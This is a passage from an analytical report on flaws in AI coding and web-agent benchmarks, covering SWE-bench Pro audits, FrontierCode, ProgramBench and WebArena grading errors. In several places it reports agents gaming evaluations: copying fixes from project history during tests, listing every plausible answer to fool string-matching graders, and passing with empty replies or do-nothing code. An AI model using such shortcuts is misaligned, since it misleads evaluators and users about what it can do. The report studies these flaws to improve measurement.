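Meanwhile, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score, 587 passes out of 731, is hard to reconcile with the audit. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249, the minimum is 105. Scores have risen further since then. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), a November document that compares a new model with its competitors, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, or 657 passes. Depending on which count is used, at least 126 or 175 of those must have been on tasks that OpenAI's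 reviewers had rejected.

Part of the explanation is that low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass. OpenAI's agents placed 4.1% of the benchmark in this group and its engineers placed 9.4%, or about 30 and 69 tasks. Excluding these leaves some 170 to 180 tasks whose tests or instructions, in the reviewers' judgment, should make a correct solution fail. The score of 80.3% still requires passing at least 26 to 36 of them, and Claude Opus 5.5's score of 89.9% requires passing at least 96 to 106, which is more than half.

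An agent could pass a task that reviewers called broken for any of four reasons. It may infer the missing details from the style of the surrounding code. It may remember the original fix from training. It may have found the fix during the test, since Pro's environments included the project's later history. Or the reviewers may have been too quick to call the task broken. OpenAI tried to limit that last risk by giving its investigating agents the whole repository, so they could check whether nearby code supplied the missing details. The totals don't show how many passes each explanation accounts for. For tasks like the one with the two spaces, however, good inference is the least likely explanation, because careful reading leads the agent to the wrong answer.

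OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement.

### What happens when someone corrects the instructions

Supplying a task's missing information and seeing whether agents now pass the same tests is a more direct check of whether the task was unfair than asking reviewers for their opinion. Dan and colleagues did this while preparing their revised version of Pro. They examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 of which every system they tried had failed in the original version. After the repair, all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18.

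One of these tasks asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program should use its folder's name instead. Agents reported "Sample.app", which is the folder's name, but the test expected "Sample". Once the instructions said to remove the ending, all five systems passed, so they had evidently been able to write the program already.

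Total scores differ just as much. The Sage report lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.8% on the original Pro, while Dan and colleagues measured 95.5% on their version. Claude Opus 5 went from 76.5% to 99.4%. Dan and colleagues had discarded 89 tasks, but even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of them, removing them would have raised its score only to about 68%. The comparison is rough because the runs were separate and may have used different scaffolds and budgets, but it suggests that by late 2026 most of the failures on the original Pro had little to do with the agents' ability to write code.

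The grading software, not the tests, caused some of those failures. Before running the hidden tests, the old grader copied them into the repository the agent had edited. If the agent had already updated a sample file that the tests also changed, the copying failed and the agent failed the task. Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 failed a combined 44 runs this way, and none after Dan and colleagues repaired the grader.

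### Too strict or too lenient?

Both of OpenAI's audits mainly found tests that reject correct code, while other researchers studying the same family of benchmarks have mostly found tests that accept incorrect code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench and point out that a patch can pass without doing what the developers expected, because tests are rarely exhaustive. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, built a tool that uses a language model to write additional tests, because the original ones often accept patches that leave the issue unresolved.

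The largest figures come from *SWE-ABS* (2026), a later project by Yu, Cao and colleagues that included some of the same researchers. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed on Verified, from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). One weakness of the original tests is that they may never run some of the code that a patch changes. Dan and colleagues found an extreme case in a Pro task to add a store for recently used data. The tests covered only error cases, so an agent could pass with one function that always reported finding nothing and another that did nothing.

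Stronger tests can also reject correct patches if they require an incidental detail of the reference solution, as Pylint's tests do. The 19.78% is therefore the share of patches that failed stricter tests, and the share that are defective could be somewhat lower.

Datacurve, a startup, tried to measure both errors. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 random tasks from Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for 900 attempts in total. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By this standard, Pro's graders accepted incorrect work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. Datacurve's own site gives rounded figures of 8% and 25%.

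Both percentages must be shares of all attempts, because VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong, and 24% and 8.5% add up to 32.5%. If the graders had instead rejected 24% of the correct attempts and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, their overall error rate would fall between those two figures. The graders therefore look considerably worse than the percentages suggest. If half of all attempts passed, for instance, then 17% of the passes were incorrect and 48% of the failures were correct.

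The estimate is also less precise than it would be with 900 independent attempts, because a faulty test tends to affect every attempt at its task. In the worst case, the sample gives only as much information as 30 independent attempts. The standard error of the 24% is then √(0.24 × 0.76 / 30), or about 8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 39%.

Datacurve published its audit to launch a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, whose graders it said made the same errors only 0.3% and 1.1% of the time. Soon after, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) reported an independent check that ran the reference solution of each of the benchmark's 113 tasks through that task's own tests. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run one at a time. Kim leaves open whether the tasks were broken from the start, the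 tests gave unstable results, or the environment had changed since the launch. The four failures are compatible with Datacurve's low error rates, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, but they show that Datacurve's sample was too small to establish that every task was sound.

Datacurve has a stake in the result, but its figures for Pro fit OpenAI's fairly well. The 170 to 180 tasks expected to reject honest work make up 23% to 25% of the benchmark, and the low-coverage tasks make up 4% to 9%. The match is partly luck, because one audit counted attempts and the other counted tasks, but neither audit gives a reason to doubt the other.

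| Audit | What the auditors examined | Right work rejected | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 tasks in Verified that o3 often failed | 82 tasks | not counted |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | 11,041 patches that had passed on Verified | not counted | 2,184 patches |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious tasks in Pro | 170 to 180 tasks | 30 to 69 tasks |
| Datacurve, May 2026 | 900 attempts at 30 random tasks in Pro | 24% of attempts | 8.5% of attempts |
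| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | all 731 public tasks in Pro | 403 tasks | 56 tasks |

Most of the disagreement comes from which tasks and patches each team examined. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. *SWE-ABS* covered only patches that had passed, where the errors come from lenient tests. Neither could have found many errors of the opposite kind. In their totals, Dan and colleagues count a task as repaired if any of its own files changed, but 223 of the 403 tasks needed changes only to the files that control grading, such as a script that ran far more tests than it had to. Many of those 223 tasks may never have received a wrong verdict.

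On Verified, the two errors, passing wrong code and failing correct code, could almost cancel out. With the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But if that agent had also written correct code for all 82 faulty tasks and failed every one, correcting those results would add 16.4 points and bring its score to 78.6%. This is the most generous case, and the true score is probably lower. A total can thus be roughly right even when the tests misgrade about a third of the tasks, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the individual results to learn what agents can't do or to train a model.

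### How much should the instructions reveal?

A large share of the false fails occur because the tests call a function by a name the agent has no way of knowing. Specifications can reveal these names, as Pro's do, but this can give away much of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) compares several rules for choosing which names to disclose. Pro's specifications reveal an average of 17.2 names per task, compared with 1.2 under a rule that discloses only the names through which the tests and the code interact. In the Pylint task, this rule would disclose get_annotation.

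The other sixteen or so names mostly describe how the original programmers organised their solution. Agents benefit from them on Pro, and the study found that open-source models lost more performance than others when the list was cut down. Weaker models may gain more from having part of the design done for them, so this result does not prove that the tests needed the names. If that is the explanation, a generous specification makes models look more alike than they are.

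Dan and colleagues required the instructions to describe any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. One of Pro's original specifications directed the agent to edit the block of code around a particular call in a particular function. The revised version specifies only which error the application should report when decryption fails. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference solution was written, because no fair instructions could have fixed those tasks. Even with a clear rule, people disagree about how much the instructions can reveal. The engineers who reviewed the suspected faults rejected 45 of them, including 26 claims that the instructions gave too much away.

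### Do grading errors change who comes first?

If faulty tests changed every agent's score by the same amount, a buyer could ignore them. *SWE-ABS* offers the best evidence on this for Verified. The stronger tests lowered scores a great deal, but their effect on the order of the agents is hard to distinguish from chance. The 30 agents lost 2,184 passes in total, an average of 73 tasks or 14.6 points each. The agent in first place lost 83 tasks, or 16.6 points, and dropped to fifth. The extra two points probably moved it four places because the leading agents were so close together. On the original tests, *Coding Agents Have Converged* could not separate any neighbouring pair in the top thirty.

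A fault can cause larger distortions when it interacts with one agent's habits. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. After the change, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

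Artificial Analysis switched benchmarks because some models had been copying fixes from the projects' history, and the switch changed the tasks as well as the graders. Strict tests may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, or copying may have raised its rivals' scores. Separating these effects would require rerunning both agents on the same repaired tasks with the history removed. Dan and colleagues did this for newer models. Claude Opus 5 still finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 4 points instead of the 17 on the original Pro.

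## Does passing a software benchmark mean an agent can do software engineering?

The best agents now pass nearly every task on the older software benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, which passed almost all of the repaired SWE-bench Pro, also led Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in September 2026 with 97.0%. That score is hard to trust because it must include passes on at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged seriously faulty. Even if the agent earned every pass and the tests graded it correctly, whether it can do software engineering would depend on how much of the job the tasks cover.

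### What the tasks contain

The original SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but more than half come from just two. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 from Django and 386 from SymPy. Later sets are broader. The SWE-bench team maintains a multilingual set of 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

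Programming language is probably the least serious gap. On the Kotlin Benchmark, which tests a language common in Android apps, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 75.3% of tasks in November 2026. JetBrains, which develops Kotlin, also sells Junie, an agent that came fifth. The Kotlin tasks differ from the Python ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but agents can clearly work in other languages.

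The fixes in Verified are small. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI agent evaluator METR, examined a sample in which the human fix changed about 17 lines on average. Some newer benchmarks require more code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that solutions in DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark, need around 5.5 times as many lines as those in Pro. GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of DeepSWE's tasks, so length alone doesn't make a task unsolvable.

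Pro's detailed specifications also include much of the design work that an engineer would otherwise have to do. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* includes an example from Pro in which the agent has to add Google Books as a data source for a library catalogue. The instruction has 6,008 characters and includes about 39 names from the code. It specifies which files to change, the new functions' names, inputs and outputs, and what to do when a search finds two books. The sample request printed beside it has 639 characters and no names from the code.

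The benchmark leaves out other parts of the job altogether. The agent can't ask what the person reporting a bug meant, no reviewer sends the patch back, and nobody has to maintain the code a year later. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges that the benchmark omits. Nearly all the code is public, whereas most professional programmers work on private systems with rules they learn from colleagues.

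### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR tested one of these omissions directly. It recruited four maintainers of projects in Verified (two from scikit-learn, one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers worked in GitHub, on a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue arose, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

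They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the noise in human review and divides by it:

adjusted merge rate = share of attempts that maintainers would merge / 0.68

The maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. The five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, which implies that the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts. The adjusted merge rate divides a model's rate by the 68% human rate, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets 50%. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

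Part of this gap comes from faulty patches that better tests could catch. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for breaking a project's conventions, but they rejected others, the false passes discussed earlier, because the patch broke something else or failed to fix the bug. The mix of reasons also varied by model. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

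The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from only 47 human fixes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be 18 to 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found a valid patch among the failed ones for only one issue, so the assumption probably matters little for these models.

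The comparison with humans is also unequal, because the human fixes had already been through review once, while the agents had a single attempt and no feedback. METR says it isn't claiming a limit on what agents can do, since better prompting might remove many of the complaints. In the agents' favour, it asked reviewers to overlook missing tests. Merge rates may have improved more slowly than scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference mostly disappears when the analysis includes only the models that were best at their release. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how usable patches were in 2025, but weak evidence about the size of the gap today, because its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

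Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the maintainer's standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer lists criteria for a good patch and marks as blockers those it must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

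The graders run ordinary tests of behaviour, which a language model can adjust when a valid solution uses different function names. They also limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may add. The agent must also write its own tests, which have to fail on the unrepaired code, because a test that passes before the repair hasn't detected the problem.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each will go to the new destination. The maintainer made this a blocker, and no test of the program's current output would catch it.

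In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the 50 easiest. The headline score therefore depends heavily on which subset Cognition reports. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. The share of mergeable patches can be higher than these scores, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose marks on style.

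METR's baseline suggests some caution about the criteria. If maintainers turn down a third of the fixes that their own projects once merged, then one maintainer's list of blockers must contain some personal preference. Writing the list down makes the grading consistent, but other maintainers may still disagree with it. Cognition advertises that its graders do 81% better than Pro's, but in its announcement it uses that figure for false passes in one place and for all grading errors in another. It has a commercial interest in both the standard and the results because it runs Claude models inside Devin, as Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes. The June scores are from the first version, and the public leaderboard has since moved on to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

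### Benchmarks that widen the task

Short, natural requests make it more likely that fixed tests will reject valid code, as in the Pylint task. Senior SWE-Bench avoids this by having experts write instructions for what to check, which a second agent turns into tests that fit the submitted solution. The benchmark's bug tasks begin with a user's complaint and require the agent to start the software and investigate. A "basic" solve means the code behaves correctly. A "tasteful" solve must also stay within limits on bloat and earn minimum quality scores from language models. Snorkel AI sells data to AI developers, so it gains if they decide their models need to learn this kind of work.

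*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a three-way tie on 30 July 2026 between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had tasteful solves on 33 of 95 tasks (34.7%), but only 13 tasks were solved tastefully by all three. Opus 5 led on basic solves with 62.1%, so more than two-fifths of its working solutions did not meet the quality standard for a tasteful solve.

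Counting quality can also change the ranking. Earlier that month, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) had reported that GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 on basic solves, by 56.8% to 46.5%, but trailed it on tasteful ones, by 15.9% to 29.1%. Three weeks later, GPT-5.5's tasteful rate was 29.5%. By then, Snorkel AI had replaced its single judge with a panel of two models, run more trials and enlarged the scored set from 88 tasks to 95. Solving all seven extra tasks would have raised GPT-5.5's rate to only 22%, and the new panel was on average slightly stricter. Much of the gap between its two tasteful scores may therefore have come from the first judge or from chance.

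*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no existing code, only a program's user documentation and a compiled copy that it can run but not read. The agent has to write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the two programs' behaviour. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter, and the median original has 8,635 lines. In May 2026, none of nine models passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks.

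The zeros are due in large part to the pass mark, which requires a program to pass every test. The median task has 770 tests. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each one, independently, it would pass them all only 46% of the time, and at 99% it would almost never do so. Real tests overlap, so the actual odds are better, but a very useful program can still fail.

The benchmark also has a fairness problem, because the agent that wrote the tests could read the original source code and the agent under test cannot. Yang and colleagues reply that the agent under test can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original program, and their audit found no tests that used undocumented options. The answers are therefore available, but an agent without the source code may have no reason to try the input that produces some obscure behaviour. Vetto, which sells such tasks,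 audited the original benchmark and produced *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task revision that adds controls for duplicated tests and unfair requirements.

ProgramBench is meant to test software design, and the agent makes every design decision, but the grader assesses none of them. Models tended to write one large file with long functions, very unlike the human-written originals, and such a program would pass if its behaviour matched the original's. Most of the team works at Meta, which develops its own models, but none of those were among the nine tested.

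Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks built on private production code that the company licensed from other businesses. In one, a billing service is issuing invoices without tax. The request gives the rules in business terms: some clients set their own rate, others need a rate from an outside tax service, and exempt customers pay no tax. The agent must find where these rules belong in the code and connect the billing service to a simulated version of the tax service.

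Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task eight times. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8%, a difference of four runs out of 80. But there are only ten tasks, and repeated runs can't make up for a small sample, as with Datacurve's audit. If success depended entirely on the task, the standard error of the top score would be about 15 points. Real-SWE is probably closer to an ordinary programming job than the other benchmarks here, but its scores are the hardest to generalise from.

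Terminal-Bench 3.0 covers more than programming. Its 74 tasks span seven domains, and agents working at the command line may have to produce a database snapshot, a machine-checked proof, an engineering drawing or a musical score. A separate environment then checks the files. GPT-5.6 Sol led at release with 34.4%, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* later reported 43.5% for Claude Opus 5. Scores on version 2.1 are much higher, with GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which leaves less room for differences between the leading models. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0. But the total score on 3.0 combines all seven domains, with about ten tasks in each, so it is a poor measure of software engineering in particular. The sponsors include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models the benchmark ranks, and data sellers such as Scale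 AI and Turing.

| Benchmark | Gap it tries to close | Tasks | Grader | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | mergeable code | 150 | tests, scope limits and model judges | 51.8% on all tasks (June 2026) |
| Senior SWE-Bench | short requests, code quality | 95 scored | adapted tests and model judges | 34.7% tasteful, 62.1% basic (July 2026) |
| ProgramBench | whole programs | 200 | hidden tests of behaviour | 0% (May 2026) |
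| Real-SWE | private company code | 10 | a verifier for each task | 38.8% (September 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | varied command-line work | 74 | checks on the files produced | 43.5% (2026) |

These scores are far below the 97% on Verified, but they don't show that agents fail at most software engineering. Several of these benchmarks use tasks chosen for their difficulty, whereas programmers also do many easy tasks. None of the five uses a random sample of programmers' work, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that an agent can do 35% of the job.

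### Paid work and everyday programming

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, when the top scores on Verified were already above 70%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2, while the other models in its table scored between about 18% and 21%. Many of the projects have nothing to do with programming, so the index doesn't measure how much of a software engineer's job an agent could take over. It does show that agents once scored high on small, well-specified tasks while failing almost all whole projects, and that their failure rate on those projects then fell quickly.

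Early field evidence was consistent with this. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models could then complete 40% to 52% of Verified. However, the experiment measured people using a tool, so the result depended on how much time they spent prompting and checking, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

The narrow benchmarks were probably still worth following, because reading unfamiliar code, finding a fault and checking a change are part of almost all programming. An agent that improves at them should become more useful generally. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that an index combining many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of how long a task agents can complete sped up by 40% later that year. Both measures consist of test tasks, so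 their agreement is only modest evidence that agents became more useful in practice. Programmers' experience is more independent. *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer of almost four decades who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and describes the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November, used with Claude Code, as a key moment. Agents now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

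This shows that the rising scores reflected some real improvement. It is weaker evidence that a particular score measures engineering ability, because people at those laboratories still decide what to build and review much of what the agents write. The best score on Verified also rose by only six points in the half-year around that November, even though some programmers felt then that their work had changed completely. An agent that can't fix a 17-line bug can't maintain a large project, so a low score on small repairs is informative. A score near 100% rules out that weakness but doesn't show whether the agent can do the rest of the job.

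## Do web benchmarks measure the ability to use the web?

A software benchmark can save a complete copy of a project and give it to every agent. Websites are harder to preserve because most of their code and data sit on the owner's servers and change without notice. Some web benchmarks therefore use websites built for the purpose, while others send agents to live ones.

### Copied websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own websites for *WebArena*. They sorted about 200 examples from their browsing histories by type of site and made a working site for each of the four most prominent types: an online shop, a discussion forum like Reddit, a code-hosting site, and the administration pages of a shop. They added a map and a copy of Wikipedia, filled the sites with data from real ones, and wrote scripts that reset everything to the same starting state. This lets researchers test every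 agent on the same pages, without CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

WebArena has only one site of each kind, so an agent that learns where the shop keeps its sales reports does better on every task that needs them, but may do no better on another shop. The 812 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, because they come from 241 templates with different details filled in.

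Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. Half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance instead of a travel time, so a higher score is possible. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%. When its instructions also told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, it completed only 11.70%, because it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible.

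### How WebArena grades

For tasks that need a text answer, WebArena has three kinds of grader. One requires the answer to match the reference exactly, another requires it to contain the reference, and the third uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same. For tasks that change something, a script finds the relevant page or record and looks for certain words. For example, when the agent has to ask on the forum "whether I need a car in NYC", the script opens the latest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC", so an agent that posted "Is a car necessary in NYC?" would fail.

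*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a case in which a grader marked a correct answer as a failure. The task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. One agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, but the grader accepted only the park's name by itself.

False passes occur on WebArena tasks designed to be impossible. In one, the agent has to find the shop's phone number, which the site doesn't list, and should reply that the number isn't available. Zhu and colleagues found that the GPT-4 grader also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Graders that check whether a reply contains the reference answer can also be fooled, because an agent can list every plausible answer and pass if one is right. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%, and attribute the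 higher figure to string matching.

Lù and colleagues found the opposite overall when they compared experts' verdicts on runs by four agents with the results from WebArena's own graders.

| Agent | Success according to experts | Success according to WebArena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
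| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 points |

The two findings are compatible. The published percentages imply 310 runs, of which WebArena's graders passed 81. Experts confirmed 64 of these passes, so 17 runs (5.5%) were false passes, close to Zhu and colleagues' upper figure. But the experts counted 119 successes in all, so the graders had also rejected 55 successful runs (17.7%), about three times the number of false passes.

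These errors also changed the ranking. The experts ranked GPT-4o second, but the graders ranked it third, behind Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence for this reversal is thin, because each agent attempted only about 78 tasks and Qwen2.5-VL led by three. It is more worrying that the two agents the experts rated highest lost by far the most. A uniform error rate can't explain this, since Llama 3.3 lost less than a fifth of its successes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost more than two-fifths. One possible reason is that some models answer in full sentences more often than others.

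Graders also reject successful runs by newer models. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset and reviewed every run that the graders had failed. In each of four set-ups, they found 9 to 14 failed runs that had actually succeeded. Counting these as passes raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They didn't recheck the runs that the graders had passed, so the corrected scores may be too high.

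In one set-up in the audit, raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 seemed to reduce GPT-5.5's passes from 49 to 43. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57. Some agents had reached a valid result but then stopped or answered in a form that the graders didn't accept. A developer who trusted the original scores might have kept the lower limit unnecessarily.

### What the repaired version changed

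*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 tasks, clarifies vague instructions and replaces much of the grading. Agents must now return a structured record with separate fields for the type of work they did, whether it succeeded, and any data they found. The grader no longer uses a language model. It converts dates, prices and similar values to a common form, so that "Jan" and "January" match. It checks what an agent did on a site using a recording of the traffic between the browser and the server, so researchers can also regrade old runs without restarting the websites.

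The new record also catches some false passes. The *WebArena-Verified* documentation from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains the new version, gives an example in which an agent has to retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader passed this because it checked only the page. The new grader also requires the agent to report that it was retrieving data.

The repair reduced false failures by about 11% on the one baseline agent the team evaluated. The improvement is modest compared with the losses Lù and colleagues measured, and testing a single agent can't show whether the ranking changed.

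Reading browser traffic also has a drawback, because it can miss tasks completed without the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents Baya, an agent that can use a site's programming interface instead of clicking. When Baya creates a requested forum post this way, the new grader doesn't count it because the browser never sent the expected message. The grader therefore tests whether the agent used a browser, which matters for research on browser use but not to a user who just wants the post created.

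Even copied websites can become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need could not be downloaded. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for computers and phones, made its own corrections to 71 tasks in the original set, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders when the correct number was 21.

These differences make the current record hard to interpret. Steel.dev, a company that sells browsers for agents, lists 52 WebArena systems, with WebTactix first at 74.34%. That is 594 passes on 799 tasks, with 13 left out, and the same passes would give 73.2% on all 812. The score is close to the students' 78.24%, but the leading systems can't be compared closely if they were graded on slightly different tasks. The graders accepted only 54% of the successful runs in Lù and colleagues' sample, so an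 agent that scores 74% must at least phrase its answers in a form they accept. WebArena may be close to its noise ceiling, but these figures don't establish that.

### Live websites

WebVoyager gives agents 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Because the right answer can change from day to day, a language model judges each run from its screenshots and the agent's final answer.

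Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two people check every task. More than 75 included fixed dates that have since passed, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Researchers update these dates differently, and a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. One task tells the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, though the benchmark's makers only wanted it to find one. Another asks for locksmiths who are open now, so the answer depends on the time of day. About 15% of the tasks ask for facts that a model may remember, such as the men's 100-metre world record. Results also depend on the country the agent connects from, which many published studies don't disclose.

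Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks, each of which names the website to use and has any dates set when the test runs. OpenAI's browser agent Operator completed 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original. Some of the difference comes from the revision being harder, since it replaced easy tasks and counted a task as failed if the agent finished on a different site. Operator's success ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, so the choice of sites alone could change the overall score substantially. Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which develops its own web agents.

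### A search engine as the baseline

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of WebVoyager requires navigating a website. The study used an agent that could only search Google, open one of the results and check whether the answer was there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks. This is a failure of task validity, since an agent can pass these tasks without using a site's menus, filters or forms.

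They then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They started with Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks written by crowdworkers. Of the 650 tasks they checked, 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference solutions. They kept 167, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones, leaving out vague tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. The search agent solved 22% of a sample from the new benchmark, including almost half of the easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but only 3% of the hard ones, which take at least eleven.

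Xue and colleagues ran six agents on the full set, and at least two people graded each run.

| Agent | Human grading | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

Operator and Browser Use both had reported scores of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, but on the new tasks Operator succeeded twice as often as Browser Use. WebVoyager therefore did not show a large difference between two leading agents, which is a more serious fault than inflating both scores.

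The paper's best-known finding is that several newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which came out in early 2024. This is fair, but they didn't do measurably worse either, since the bottom four agents are within 2.7 points of each other and each score has a standard error of about 2.6. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google, which may explain some of the drop in scores from WebVoyager. The rule isolates the skill of navigating a site, but real users seldom impose it.

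The second column of scores comes from WebJudge, an automatic judge that the same team developed. It lists what the task requires, picks out the relevant screenshots, then uses them and the record of the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model.

WebJudge's 85.7% agreement with people is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that marked every run a failure would agree with them on 69% of SeeAct's runs. Its errors also affect some agents more than others. Compared with human scoring, WebJudge lowered Claude Computer Use 3.7's success rate by 9 points and Operator's by only 3, which widened the gap between the top two agents from 5 points to 11. It is accurate enough to distinguish an agent at 60% from one at 30%, but not to rank agents with similar scores.

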